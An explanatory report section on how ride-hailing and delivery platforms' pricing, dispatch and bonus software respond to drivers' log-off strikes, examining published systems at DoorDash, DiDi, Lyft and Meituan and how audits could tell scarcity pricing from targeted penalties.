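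A few drivers get trips at close to 0.90, but many get trips at well below 0.80, and all of them wait longer. After waiting costs, their combined payoff is 0.16 per unit of time, compared with 0.73 at the steady price. Customers who get a ride pay less on average, so they are better off as a group, at least if it is right to leave out those who would have kept waiting for a car, as the model does.

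No driver can do better by breaking the agreement alone, because a driver who came online early would be almost the only one available, and the software would send them on long trips to reach customers. The pattern can therefore continue even though drivers lose more than three-quarters of their payoff. The paper proves that, under fairly mild conditions on demand, drivers as a group lose from every stable cycle of this kind if the market is busy enough to keep pickup times short.

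That result compares the cycle with a company that sets the ideal price, so it is less damaging to drivers' tactics than it sounds. The drivers at Reagan National said they switched off their apps because Uber was taking 35% to 40% of the fare and the rest did not cover their expenses. If pay is normally well below the ideal, a cycle may still be an improvement. The model also leaves out bargaining. Drivers who strike for a permanent raise may accept low earnings for a night to get it, whereas drivers in a price cycle gain only what they collect before the fare falls.

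The paper's remedy is a minimum price. Drivers have less reason to switch off if the price can't fall very far, and the floor doesn't penalise those who do. In the example, any floor between 0.60 and 0.80 rules out stable cycles. Slowing price rises would work too, but for drivers who make $20 an hour, the fare could rise by no more than about 33 cents a minute, which would be too slow for real shortages.

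### Refusing an order to raise the next offer

Scarcity pricing can also apply to a single order, and the #DeclineNow campaign relied on this. Refusing an order normally raises the pay only for the next courier who sees it, so a courier gains from refusing only if others refuse too.

In the model by Sigg and colleagues, a delivery costs the courier $3.60 in fuel and wear. A $4 order therefore leaves 40 cents, while an order at the campaign's $7 threshold leaves $3.40. With 30 couriers, just enough to carry all the orders, everyone makes two deliveries an hour, so participants net $6.80 an hour and non-participants net 80 cents. When a participant refuses an order, another courier is rarely idle to take it, so it keeps coming back to the same participant until the price reaches $7.

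Real platforms usually have more couriers than they need. With 60 couriers, twice as many as necessary, the model's formulas give roughly these hourly earnings after costs:

| Share of couriers taking part | Participants | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | $0.40 |
| 10% | $0 | $0.50 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.40 |
| 90% | $3.10 | $3.30 |

In a small campaign, participants bear all the risk, because outsiders take almost every order before it reaches $7. When half the couriers take part, participants do better than they would without a campaign, but outsiders do much better still.

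At 90% participation, the two groups earn nearly the same. The six outsiders can carry only a fifth of the orders, so the app has to keep raising its offers for the rest until participants accept. The incentive to defect shrinks to about 20 cents an hour. In a further test, participants did slightly better when the app could offer each order only to the ten nearest couriers than when it could choose anyone.

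Sigg and colleagues recommend that participants work in shifts, which reduces the surplus of couriers but also lowers the participants' share of those online. If 80 of 100 couriers take part and split into two shifts of 40, only 60 couriers are online at once, and the participants' share falls from 80% to 67%. In the simulations, this trade-off is worthwhile for large campaigns. Shifts also require participants to stay offline at agreed times, so the campaign becomes partly a log-off.

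Evidence from real apps is thin. Sigg and colleagues report an experiment in which DoorDash couriers who accepted every order made $12.41 an hour before expenses, while those who refused low offers made $21.15. That shows the value of being selective, but not that refusals led the app to raise its offers, because a courier who skips bad orders can earn more per hour even if the app never changes a price.

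James Farrar, founder of the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, said Deliveroo raised its offer for one job from £6.04 to £9.20 as he kept refusing it over 90 minutes. The offer may have risen because he refused it or just because the order was getting older. In October 2026 a claim spread online that couriers in France were using several phones to refuse Uber Eats orders until the pay reached €15. Tech Times UK could not verify the claim in *Migrant Delivery Workers in France Use Multiple Phones* (2026), and Uber's documentation does not confirm that refusals raise pay.

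Even if the rise is real, companies can weaken the tactic through recruitment. A member of a #DeclineNow Facebook group told Sigg and colleagues that platforms keep recruiting people who accept low offers because they don't know any better. In the table's terms, more couriers compete for each order and a smaller share of them refuse.

Refusals may also reduce the number of offers a courier gets, as in the earlier example of a falling acceptance forecast. One driver on UberPeople claimed that requests for UberPOOL, a shared-ride service, stopped after he or she had ignored them for two or three days. The driver was delighted, because drivers disliked shared rides, but the same response would penalize a courier who wants the work and is holding out for better pay.

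### Bonuses for staying online and lockouts for leaving

The scarcity explanation is most convincing when nobody has adjusted the pricing software to account for log-offs, but researchers have proposed doing so. Tripathy, Bai and Heese (2023), in *Driver collusion in ride-hailing platforms*, suggest two ways to stop drivers from logging off to raise the fare: a bonus for staying online, and a "freeze period" during which drivers who log off cannot return. Fielbaum, Salas and colleagues (2024), in *Idle wage as a tool to regulate the relationship between ride-hailing platforms*, describe this as a carrot-and-stick approach.

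Tripathy's 2021 dissertation, *Optimal Strategies in Platform Economies*, models how drivers can trigger surge pricing together. In the model, surge pricing starts when drivers are busy for more than a certain share of their time. Drivers can reach that level artificially by taking turns to go offline, and they share the earnings equally. This pays best when customers mind waiting moderately, as they might at an airport or a concert with few other ways home. If customers hate waiting, too many leave when drivers go offline. If they hardly mind waiting, they care more about price, and the surge fare drives them away.

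In some of these cases, the company also gains from the higher fares. Tripathy suggests this may explain why platforms have not acted more forcefully against switch-offs.

If the company loses out when drivers switch off, it can pay them as much to stay online as they would have made by switching off. Suppose drivers in a town make 100 trips an hour at $10 each, or $1,000. If they took turns going offline, they could make 75 trips at $16 each, or $1,200. A bonus of $2 a trip would also bring their earnings from 100 trips to $1,200, so they would have no reason to switch off.

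If customers pay $15 for a normal trip and $19 during a surge, the company keeps $225 an hour when the drivers switch off and $300 when it pays the bonus. It kept $500 before drivers discovered the tactic. The drivers therefore keep everything they could have gained, and the company recovers only part of its loss. If the surge fare were $21, the company would keep $375 during a switch-off and would do better not to offer the bonus.

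The freeze period costs the company nothing directly. A driver who makes $20 an hour loses $10 in a half-hour freeze, which would roughly cancel out the smaller surges at Reagan National. The freeze would have to last nearly an hour to outweigh a $19 surge. But it would also lock out drivers who log off to eat or use the toilet. Tripathy acknowledges that a long freeze could disrupt drivers' routines and make the work less attractive, although the model does not include these effects.

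Both tools target brief switch-offs, but they would affect a strike differently. A one-hour lockout would have little effect on a driver who plans to stay offline all day. It might even strengthen the strike, because a driver who logged off at six and was tempted by a bonus at ten past would have to wait until seven, and might no longer be tempted by then. The bonus for staying online is a more serious threat to a strike, because strikers would lose it along with their normal pay.

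If a company adopted these tools, the four explanations would be harder to separate. The lockout would be a blind rule, since it applies to everyone who logs off, but people would have chosen it to defeat collective action. Tripathy's account makes such a decision plausible. Researchers at DiDi said the company had seen drivers switch off together to trigger surge prices. Platforms already pay bonuses for continued work, though usually for other reasons. Neither the dissertation nor the later article gives an example of a company that has introduced a lockout to deter switch-offs.

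Payments for staying online can also serve a purpose unrelated to log-offs. Fielbaum and colleagues study an "idle wage", an idea from a debate over ride-hailing law in Chile, which would pay drivers for all the time they are connected, including time without a passenger. The aim is to make their income more predictable. Strikers would forfeit this wage too, so logging off would cost them more, but a union might reasonably want the wage anyway.

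### Telling a price response from a targeted one

If scarcity alone sets the price, a log-off that removes 60% of drivers should raise pay as much as a storm that does the same, as long as customers want the same number of rides. Pay should start to rise after drivers leave and fall back as they return. A bonus announced beforehand, like some of those in India, therefore needs another explanation. Two drivers parked side by side should also be offered the same amount, whether or not they joined the last log-off.

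Suppose a shortage of that size adds $3 a trip during a storm in the hypothetical town, but $8 during a log-off. Scarcity pricing explains $3 of the log-off increase, but not the other $5. If the app offers the $5 only to the 30 drivers most likely to return, it is targeting them, though it could have learned to do that on ordinary evenings. A smaller increase than in the storm could also be a targeted response, for example if the software had learned to ignore the airport switch-offs discussed earlier.

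Comparing drivers is harder if their pay already differs for other reasons. Richardson (2026), in *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, reports that Worker Info Exchange International has sued Uber in Amsterdam over its systems for setting pay and allocating work, on behalf of drivers in seven European countries. According to the claim, affected UK drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. If an app pays two drivers different amounts for similar trips on a normal Friday, a difference during a log-off means little unless it is larger than usual or corresponds to whether they have joined strikes.

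## What deployed systems can see and change

A dispatch system must meet four conditions before it can learn to single out strikers. It needs data on individual workers to identify who joined a log-off. It must also be able to make decisions about individual workers, such as setting a personal bonus or choosing who gets an order. It must optimize over a period long enough to include the benefits of ending or discouraging log-offs. And its training data must contain enough past log-offs for it to learn what ends them.

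A system that meets only the first two conditions can still hurt strikers by accident, for example by predicting that people who refused jobs last week will refuse them again. A system that meets only the last two could learn to respond to log-offs across a district without data on who took part.

Companies have published fairly detailed descriptions of some of the systems they use, so it is possible to check most of these conditions.

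### DoorDash's five multipliers

In Wu and colleagues' system at DoorDash, a conventional optimiser still assigns orders, and the learned policy only adjusts how much weight the optimiser gives to speed. Every 20 seconds, the policy picks one of five multipliers for each store: 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. A multiplier of 1.0 leaves the engineers' setting unchanged. At 0.8, the optimiser is more likely to make a customer wait so that one courier can carry two orders, while at 1.2 it is more likely to send two couriers.

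The policy bases this choice on three store-level numbers: outstanding deliveries, supply pressure and the median time couriers wait at the restaurant. Supply pressure starts as a regional figure. The software lowers it for stores that have more suitable couriers than is typical for the region, and raises it for stores that have fewer.

The reward formula is short:

reward = − average of (α × delivery time + β × excess courier time)

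Delivery time runs from the customer's order to the drop-off. Excess courier time is the time from acceptance to drop-off, minus the time for a direct trip from the store to the customer. Suppose a customer orders at 7:00, a courier accepts at 7:05 and delivers at 7:35, and the direct trip takes 15 minutes. The delivery time is 35 minutes and the excess courier time is 15. DoorDash set α to 0.9. If β is 0.1, this delivery counts as −(0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 15) = −33. The system averages over all deliveries in the region, because neighbouring stores share couriers.

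Under this formula, the policy's reward depends little on whether a log-off succeeds. The formula averages over completed deliveries, so it leaves out orders that nobody delivers. A log-off therefore lowers the reward only by slowing the deliveries that still take place. Courier pay is not in the formula, so preventing a raise would not increase the reward, even with an unlimited horizon.

Its actual horizon is short anyway, since the weight on future rewards halves about every 23 minutes, as calculated earlier.

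DoorDash trained the policy on logged data collected in two rounds of about two days each. In every two-hour window, it chose 0.5% of its regions, or about 20, for data collection. The software picked multipliers at random in the first round. In the second, it followed an early version of the policy half the time and chose randomly the other half. The two rounds produced about 3.5 million examples, which engineers used to train a neural network with only 421 adjustable numbers. Training included a penalty that lowers the estimated value of actions with little support in the logs, so the policy is less likely to choose them.

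The trained policy does not keep learning while it runs. Wu and colleagues monitor its choices for drift and might retrain it in response, but a log-off by workers cannot change the policy before it is retrained.

A test of the learned policy ran for two weeks across about 4,000 regions. Every two hours, a random half of the regions switched to the learned policy while the others kept the fixed weight. The share of deliveries that couriers carried in batches rose by 0.495 percentage points, from a base of 47.5%. Couriers spent 1.3 seconds less on each delivery and waited 0.9 seconds less at the restaurant. Delivery times did not change significantly.

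### Why the DoorDash policy can't target a named courier

Suppose one of two couriers waiting outside a restaurant went on strike yesterday. The policy receives the same three numbers regardless of who is waiting, and its multiplier applies to every order from that store, so it has no information about the striker and no way to treat that courier differently.

Its inputs would also make a strike hard to distinguish from a storm, because they include no date, time of day or record of how quickly the number of couriers fell.

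The training data are unlikely to have contained many log-offs in any case. An eight-hour log-off in one region covers four of the two-hour windows, each with a 1 in 200 chance of selection. Even if it fell within the four days of data collection, the data had only about a 2% chance of including any of it. During a nationwide log-off, however, DoorDash would be collecting data in 20 affected regions at any time. Eight hours would supply roughly 8% of all the examples, although they would not be labelled as coming from a strike.

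The policy could still affect a log-off by changing how much the remaining couriers deliver. Suppose 40 couriers are working, a single order takes 30 minutes, and a batch of two takes 40 minutes. If half the orders travel in batches, the average order takes 25 minutes of a courier's time, and the 40 couriers deliver 96 orders an hour. Raising the batched share to 60% would increase deliveries to 100 an hour.

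But the increase in DoorDash's test was half a percentage point, not ten, which in this example would add one delivery about every five hours. The effect might be larger in a severe shortage, since the test measured an average over ordinary weeks. It could also reverse. Wu and colleagues found that during a Friday dinner peak in the San Francisco Bay Area, the policy often favoured the higher multipliers, which reduce batching. It used the lower ones only in certain combinations of backlog and supply.

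DoorDash's learned policy is therefore unlikely to penalise couriers for striking, but other parts of its dispatch system could. The optimiser that receives the multiplier still chooses a courier for each order, using predictions of whether that courier will accept. If DoorDash couriers lost work because they refused orders during a strike, those predictions would be a much more likely cause than the reinforcement learning.

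### Location values at DiDi and Lyft

DiDi's dispatcher acts on individual drivers, because it decides who gets each order. As explained earlier, the learned part of the system in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* only estimates what a location will be worth to a driver later in the day. Every two seconds, the dispatcher scores the possible pairings of drivers and orders, roughly as follows:

score = p × (fare + gain in location value − pickup penalty)

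Here p is the predicted chance that the trip will be completed. The software rescales and weights the three terms in brackets, and a matching program then finds the set of pairings with the highest total score.

The location values are the same for a striker and anyone else parked on the same street. The completion forecast might differ between them, because it comes from a separate model, trained on historical data, that uses information about the particular driver and order. If that information includes past refusals, a driver whose forecast has dropped from 90% to 72% would need an order that scores 25% better on the other terms to match a colleague still at 90%.

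The design also included a stricter rule that excluded any pairing whose forecast fell below a minimum. With a minimum of 75%, the driver at 72% would not be considered. According to Rawat, DiDi did not use this rule at large scale because its infrastructure had no simple way to supply the live performance data the rule needed.

The dispatcher's reward is the fare, which gives it little incentive to work against a raise. A raise that left fares unchanged would not affect the reward, and one that increased fares would increase it. The dispatcher also smooths out temporary price changes, including bonuses, before updating its location values every ten seconds, so a large bonus on the night of a strike would have little effect on what it learns.

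The rise in driver income mentioned earlier comes from a two-week test in five cities. The share of requests that ended in a completed trip also rose, by 0.4%. The gains came mainly from the larger cities, and income fell slightly in one of the smaller ones.

*ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) describes a later DiDi system that learns how long to hold a ride request before matching it. DiDi tested it in five Brazilian cities from 31 May to 27 June 2026. Engineers wrote the previous version's reward by hand, but the new version learns from a reward model trained on data. With DoorDash's system, anyone can read the formula and work out what the policy would gain from ending a log-off. That gain is much harder to work out when the reward is learned, even for the company's own staff.

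Lyft's matching system learns faster than either of these. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, explain that it updates its estimates continuously from live trips, whereas earlier systems often went a week between updates. Lyft started the project during the pandemic, partly because it expected a long driver shortage, and introduced the system everywhere in 2021.

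The system estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. It then values a trip by what the driver earns from it and by where the driver ends up:

value of trip = r + (1 − p)(γᵈV(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected payment, p is the chance of a cancellation, d is the length of the trip, and V(s) and V(s′) are the driver's expected earnings at the start and at the destination. Suppose a driver in Oakland can expect to earn $225 over the coming hours, and one in San Francisco $240. Ignoring discounting and cancellations, a $45 trip from Oakland to San Francisco is worth $60. If a log-off in Oakland raises expected earnings there to $260, the same trip is worth only $25. The matcher is then more likely to keep the driver in Oakland, where there are too few drivers.

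Something similar happened in Miami at New Year, when demand rose and drivers were scarce. Azagirre and colleagues show that the estimated value of a driver rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve and returned to it several days later. A log-off would probably produce the same rise and fall. Within hours, and without data from earlier strikes, the system would use the remaining drivers more efficiently, which could reduce the strike's effect. In Lyft's experiments, the new method left 13% fewer requests without a driver.

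But once supply recovers, the estimates return to normal, and the system keeps no separate record of what ended the shortage, so it would have learned nothing about strikes by the next log-off. A raise would also increase its reward, which is the driver's earnings. As at DiDi, the only obvious way it could treat a striker differently is through the cancellation forecast, if that forecast depends on the driver's own record.

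### Bonuses tied to places

Matching determines which online drivers get trips. Bonuses affect a log-off strike more directly because they can persuade people to work.

Lyft's Personal Power Zones offer drivers a fixed sum for going to a particular area and completing their next ride. *Driver Positioning and Incentive Budgeting with an Escrow Mechanism for Ridesharing Platforms* (Ong, Freund and Crapis, 2021) describes how the software sets these offers. The software calculates what share of the available drivers in each place should move and where they should go, then selects drivers at random to match those shares. It divides the money equally among the drivers it sends to the same destination. Its objective is short-run revenue from ordinary fares, and in live tests the system raised bookings by 0.5%.

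The bonus money comes from the surcharges that passengers pay when drivers are scarce. If an area has collected $300 and the software predicts that 60 drivers will respond, it offers each of them $5. If a log-off pushes the surcharges up to $450 and leaves only 20 drivers to respond, it offers each $22.50, unless that exceeds the maximum bonus. The larger bonus would reward drivers for working through the strike, but a shortage with any other cause would raise it in the same way. Offline drivers get no offer because the software makes offers only to drivers who are available for a trip.

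The current system is also designed to spend only what the surcharges bring in, so it couldn't run at a loss tonight to avoid a raise next month. In an earlier version, bonuses depended on how much an extra driver was worth at each location. Lyft sometimes spent up to 15 times its budget and had to withdraw the product from a major city.

DiDi tested a more flexible system, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *D3-Subsidy*. It forecasts how supply and demand in a city will develop over the rest of the day and sets one city-wide number, for example every two minutes. That number determines the bonus on every order:

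bonus = κ × revenue from the order, up to a maximum

If κ is 0.08, an order that brings in $10 pays a bonus of 80 cents. If drivers become scarce and the software raises κ to 0.15, the bonus rises to $1.50. A driver who is twice as responsive to money as another gets the same offer, because responsiveness cancels out when Chen and colleagues derive the formula. They also keep anything that identifies the driver out of the inputs. In a live test, completed rides rose by 1.59%.

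They imposed these restrictions for practical as well as ethical reasons. Calculating a separate bonus for every driver and order would take too long in a large city, and drivers in similar situations might object to different offers. They also trained the system on historical records rather than through live trial and error, because an experimental policy could use up the daily budget too early. This makes the system less likely to find the large, initially unprofitable bonus discussed earlier.

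A bonus system like this could still learn a citywide response to log-offs that differs from its response to other shortages. If its records included several strikes, and supply recovered from them in an unusual way, its forecasts might reflect that, and it would then offer everyone larger or smaller bonuses. Because its horizon is one day, it would set those bonuses to complete more rides before midnight, not to discourage the next strike.

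### Bonuses based on predicted response

Meituan's bonus planner has much more information about individual riders. Wu and colleagues at Meituan tested it on the daily records of 3,000 riders over 595 days. Besides ranking and grouping riders as described earlier, it selects those eligible for a bonus and forecasts how many deliveries each of them will complete each day.

A striker could therefore lose or gain an offer because of personal history. But the planner doesn't design a bonus for each rider, which would take too much computation. With 108 possible plans per group, the software can find a good combination for five groups in seconds. When Wu and colleagues tried to find the best plan for each of the 3,000 riders, the calculation had not finished after three hours. In a simulation, using five groups achieved 94.6% of the benefit of individual plans, so Meituan would gain little from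 planning for each rider.

Like most dispatch data, the records don't show why a rider was absent. The planner also needs data on how riders respond to different bonuses, which would come from a pilot lasting one to four weeks. Wu and colleagues warn that a new city, season or payment rule may need its own pilot because people may behave differently. The same surely applies to a strike, when a rider who normally works an extra hour for a bonus might refuse out of loyalty to colleagues. Wu and colleagues' evidence on how well the planner captures riders' responses has so far come from simulations.

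Managers can use the planner to respond to a strike even if the software can't detect one. They specify the days, the riders, the type of bonus and the budget, and can get a plan within minutes. Meituan intends this for events such as holidays and bad weather, but a manager who had read a union's announcement could just as easily request a plan for the day of the strike. The software would choose the bonus amounts, but the manager would decide to respond to the strike.

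Most of the related deployed systems that Wu and colleagues cite seem less personalized. An earlier Meituan system, from 2022, adds bonuses to orders that riders are reluctant to accept, to prevent cancellations. During a log-off, such a bonus goes to whoever takes the order. Uber's system, from 2024, divides budgets for driver incentives and passenger promotions among cities, and the money has to pass through other software before it reaches anyone.

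For years, companies have been able to predict how individual drivers will respond to incentives. *Predicting Individual Treatment Effects of Large-scale Team Competitions in a Ride-sharing Economy* (Ye, Ai and colleagues, 2020) used data from more than 500 contests in which teams of drivers on a large ride-hailing platform competed for money. Its models predicted how much each contest would change an individual driver's results. The predictions were meant to help design better contests, and they do not show that the platform used them to choose whom to reward. But a company with such a model has already done the hardest part of finding the drivers who would return during a log-off.

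### Pay based on predicted acceptance

A company could also vary how much it offers for each job. In *The role of individual compensation and acceptance decisions in crowdsourced delivery*, Çınar, Dullaert and colleagues (2024) calculate the cheapest offer to make to each driver for each task. Their model is academic and was tested by computer; it does not describe any company's system. It shows how individual pay would affect workers who hold out for more.

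If the company offers a driver an amount C, and the driver accepts with probability P(C), the expected cost is

P(C) × C + (1 − P(C)) × c′

where c′ is the cost of sending a professional driver after a refusal. A higher offer costs more when the driver accepts but makes a refusal less likely.

Suppose a refusal costs the company $12, and each extra dollar offered raises the chance of acceptance by ten percentage points. One driver accepts most offers, while another has often refused low ones.

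| | Willing driver | Selective driver |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of accepting $5 | 70% | 30% |
| Cheapest offer for the company | $5 | $7 |
| Chance of accepting that offer | 70% | 50% |
| Expected cost to the company | $7.10 | $9.50 |

The selective driver gets a better offer for the same work, so a driver can earn more by refusing jobs. But if both drivers are free, the company saves $2.40 by offering the job to the willing one. If it could book a professional driver in advance for $9, it would not make the selective driver an offer.

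During a log-off, the willing driver may be busy and the professional drivers scarce. If a refusal now costs $16, the best offers rise to $7 and $9. While the strike lasts, the selective driver can expect more money and more offers than on a normal day. Afterwards, the same history of refusals again puts that driver behind colleagues who accept less.

This system would fully meet the first two conditions, since it uses individual data to make individual offers. It would not have learned to break strikes, because each calculation covers only the cost of completing the current tasks. It could still make a log-off harder to sustain. Everyone can see what the company is paying people to return when the bonus is public, but an organiser might not know that the company had used individual offers to find the two dozen people willing to come back for another $2.

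### Dubal on algorithmic wage discrimination

The legal scholar Veena Dubal argues in *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023) that something like individual pay is already common in ride-hailing. She defines algorithmic wage discrimination as paying workers different hourly wages for broadly similar work, using constantly changing formulas that draw on detailed data about location, demand and the workers' own behaviour. Her evidence comes largely from years of research among drivers in California. Many could not predict what they would earn from one hour to the next, and some compared the work to gambling. In her view, such pay breaks with the long-standing expectation of equal pay for equal work.

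If she is right, individually set pay could weaken collective action even when nobody is on strike. Workers on a common rate can easily agree to ask for another dollar, but uniting around a demand is harder when each sees different offers and can't tell whether a colleague's better week was due to skill, luck or the algorithm.

Uber has denied tailoring fares to individual drivers and said that their acceptance rates, earnings and previous trips do not affect what it offers for a ride. DiDi's researchers make a similar statement about the bonuses in *D3-Subsidy*, and the paper's formula supports it.

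Interviews can't settle this disagreement. Drivers can report accurately that their pay varies, but two trips that feel alike may differ in traffic, timing or the number of other drivers nearby, which would also affect pay under a formula that uses no personal data. Trip records from many drivers would be a better test. Uber's denial also covers only fares. A company can pay everyone the same fare and still send different bonuses to different people, as DoorDash openly does, and the bonuses may well matter more in a strike.

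### The four conditions compared

Published papers don't necessarily describe everything a company uses. DiDi's engineers mention that business requirements led to several small changes in their live dispatcher, including special treatment for new drivers. Azagirre and colleagues say they greatly simplified their account of Lyft's system. A company that had built a tool to identify strikers would have good reasons not to publish it. The table therefore covers the systems only as their designers describe them.

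| System | Individual data | Individual lever | Horizon | Past log-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorDash speed weights | No | No | About half an hour | Any during four days of data collection, unmarked |
| DiDi dispatch | Possibly, in the completion forecast | Yes, who gets an order | Rest of the day | Only through changes in location values |
| Lyft matching | Possibly, in the cancellation forecast | Yes, who gets a trip | A few hours | Values return to normal afterwards |
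| Lyft area bonuses | Location and availability | Partly, random selection and equal amounts | Short run | No separate record |
| DiDi order bonuses | No | No | One day | Any in the city's records, unmarked |
| Meituan bonus planner | Yes | Partly, eligibility and group targets | The days a manager selects | Any in the riders' records, unmarked |
| Acceptance-based pay (academic model) | Yes | Yes | Current tasks | Not needed |

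None of these systems meets all four conditions. But a company runs several systems at once, and a combination could come closer. An acceptance model can supply the individual data, and the optimiser can act on them. Engineers can compare versions over a month, which is a longer horizon than any of the software has.

The shortage of past log-offs is harder to overcome. A company could make better use of the few it has by marking them in its data. Unions usually announce the date, so the software could distinguish a strike from a storm with one extra column, which someone at the company would have to decide to add.

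## How an audit could tell the explanations apart

A driver who gets fewer jobs after a strike can't tell from the app whether a trained model, a fixed formula or a manager is responsible. But the four explanations predict different things about when pay or offers change, which workers notice and how long the change lasts, so an audit could rule some of them out. No published audit appears to have done this for a strike, although researchers and companies already use most of the necessary methods.

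### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Timing | Targeting | After the strike | Company records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned optimisation | Within hours if the system has trained on earlier log-offs, otherwise after retraining | Possibly individuals, if the system has their histories | Lasts until new data or retraining changes the policy | Nobody ordered the change, and the model treats a log-off differently from an equal shortage |
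| Blind rules | When the formula next counts an absence or refusal | Everyone with the same record, whatever their reasons | Ends when the absence drops out of the score | An unchanged formula that doesn't mention strikes |
| Managerial decisions | Can begin before the log-off, once staff hear of it | Anyone the managers choose | Ends when someone reverses it | Messages, budget approvals, manual changes |
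| Scarcity pricing | Starts as workers leave and fades as they return | Everyone working in the area | Nothing, once supply recovers | The usual formula gives the same price |

Timing is the easiest to check, because a screenshot may be enough. For instance, a screenshot could have shown whether Foodpanda's riders saw their higher strike-day pay before the strike began. But an early offer doesn't always come from a manager. If strikers cancel booked shifts two days ahead, software could forecast the shortage and raise pay before anyone logs off.

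The Dublin Inquirer's *Does the Deliveroo App Undermine Workers’ Safety and Solidarity?* describes what looks like scarcity pricing. When couriers switched off the Deliveroo app during strikes one January, pay per delivery rose automatically for those still working. Ó Luain, a critic of the app, called this "scabtech" and said it could raise a normal €3 fee to €4.50. If an equally bad shortage of couriers on an ordinary evening also raised fees to €4.50, scarcity pricing would be enough to explain the increase during the strikes.

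The timing of workers' recovery after a strike can also help an auditor tell the explanations apart. In the earlier example, a courier's acceptance forecast averages her last 100 offers, including 20 she refused during the strike. If she gets 20 offers a day, her forecast starts to recover after four days and is back to normal after five. A courier who gets five a day needs 16 days to start recovering and 20 to finish. If a manager had lowered both couriers' priority and later restored it, they would recover on the same date. If a retrained model caused the change, their offers would change on the day the company installed it.

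### A staffing app and a hotel strike

The closest thing to an inquiry into an app's strike penalties concerns Instawork, which supplies temporary staff to businesses such as hotels. In July 2023 Thomas Bradley joined striking employees on the picket line at a California hotel instead of working the shift he had booked there through Instawork. Context's *California hotel workers strike back over 'union busting' app* (2023) reports him saying that the app marked him as a "no show", his rating fell, and the app cancelled his shifts for the next few days. After he skipped a shift at a second hotel to join a strike there, his account showed a one-week suspension. Instawork said it did not retaliate against workers for union activity.

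A blind rule could explain all of this if the app treats everyone who misses two shifts the same way. The union said Instawork lifted the suspension hours after Context asked about it. If so, staff could probably override the penalty, but that doesn't show they imposed it.

The hotel workers' union took its complaints to the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that investigates such complaints. The NLRB's *Hilton Anaheim Hotel (joint employer); Instawork (joint employer)* (2023), the docket for a charge involving the second hotel, shows that the union filed the charge in August 2023 and that the agency approved the charge's withdrawal in March 2025. The docket lists no finding about how the app worked.

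### The Oxford audit of Uber

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) audited Uber's pay in the UK without the company's cooperation. People in the UK can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them. Worker Info Exchange made such requests for 258 drivers, who shared the results with the Oxford researchers. The data covered 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. A response typically contained 40 to 45 files, which the researchers had to clean and join before analysing them. They worked with drivers and organisers for two years and chose what to measure partly in a session with 15 drivers.

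The main comparison was between pay before and after February 2023, when Uber began introducing "dynamic pricing", which lets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary independently. Adjusted for inflation, average pay per hour logged on fell from £22.20 in the year before the change to £19.06 in the year after. Uber's median share of the fare rose from 25% to 29%, and on some trips it took more than half. Of the 114 drivers with data for both years, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more.

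The audit did not look for strike penalties, but it did find that drivers whose hourly pay held up or rose tended to have higher acceptance rates. In the session, one driver had said that after rejecting two jobs he wondered whether the system was ignoring him. The result fits his suspicion, but the difference in acceptance rates was small, and drivers who accept more jobs may earn more per hour just because they spend less time waiting.

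Binns and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one year's trips could predict pay in the next. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 if every prediction is right and negative if the predictions are worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips. One trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips, after dynamic pricing arrived. One trained on 2023 trips scored 0.89 on 2024 trips.

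An auditor could adapt this method by training a model on ordinary shortages and using it to predict pay on the night of a strike. If the company paid drivers much more than predicted, its usual scarcity pricing would not fully explain the difference. But the score also fell to −0.05 in 2020, during the pandemic, so a bad prediction shows only that something has changed.

The audit could not isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers were changing too. The researchers also could not calculate Uber's share for the year from February 2022, because the column that had held the passenger's fare appeared to contain something else. Outsiders would have had trouble establishing what was normal before any strike that year.

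Auditors also can't assume that drivers normally get the same offers, so they have to compare each striker's offers with that driver's own offers before the strike. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* quotes Uber's chief executive telling investors in 2024 about the "targeting of different trips to different drivers based on their preferences" and behaviour. This is compatible with Uber's statement that it does not tailor fares to individuals, since the company can choose who sees a trip without changing what it pays.

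### FareShare and donated data

Researchers who can't get data from a company can ask workers to donate it. *FairFare* (2025) presents a tool for doing this and says that platforms have increasingly restricted other kinds of access, for example by banning researchers' accounts. In *FareShare* (2025), Nagaraj Rao, Dalal and colleagues describe how they extended the tool to help a drivers' union in Washington State contest deactivations.

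In Washington, a driver who wins an appeal against a deactivation can recover lost earnings, based on average daily pay over the previous 12 weeks. A driver who made $16,800 in those 84 days averaged $200 a day, so they could recover $6,000 before interest for a wrongful 30-day deactivation. The union's staff used to copy the figures from screenshots, which took two to three hours per case. FareShare downloads the driver's trips and produces a report in about two minutes. Lawyers also used the data to check companies' claims. In one dispute, a company had excluded a trip, and the trip's coordinates helped the lawyers establish that it had taken place in Washington.

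FareShare's 12-week baseline would show how far a driver's earnings fell after a strike, but not why, and the tool was not designed to detect strike penalties. A driver who strikes on New Year's Eve will probably earn less in January anyway, and FareShare has no comparison group that an auditor could use to separate that drop from a penalty. It also collects completed trips, so it would not record a job that the app offered to someone else.

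In a three-month trial, records from 35 of the 178 linked accounts failed to transfer. Uber sometimes emailed drivers a security warning that showed the login in the wrong city, which made some afraid of losing their accounts. Drivers who had just been on strike might be even more nervous about linking their accounts.

### Comparing strikers with other absent workers

An auditor needs at least two comparison groups to distinguish a strike penalty from the ordinary effect of being away. Suppose three groups of workers each averaged six job offers an hour before a strike.

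| Group | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikers | 6.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Absent for other reasons | 6.0 | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Never absent | 6.0 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

Workers who were never absent lost 0.5 offers an hour, perhaps because customers ordered less that week. Workers who were ill or on holiday lost 1.0, so ordinary absence explains another 0.5. Strikers lost 2.0, which leaves 1.0 that is specific to them. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences.

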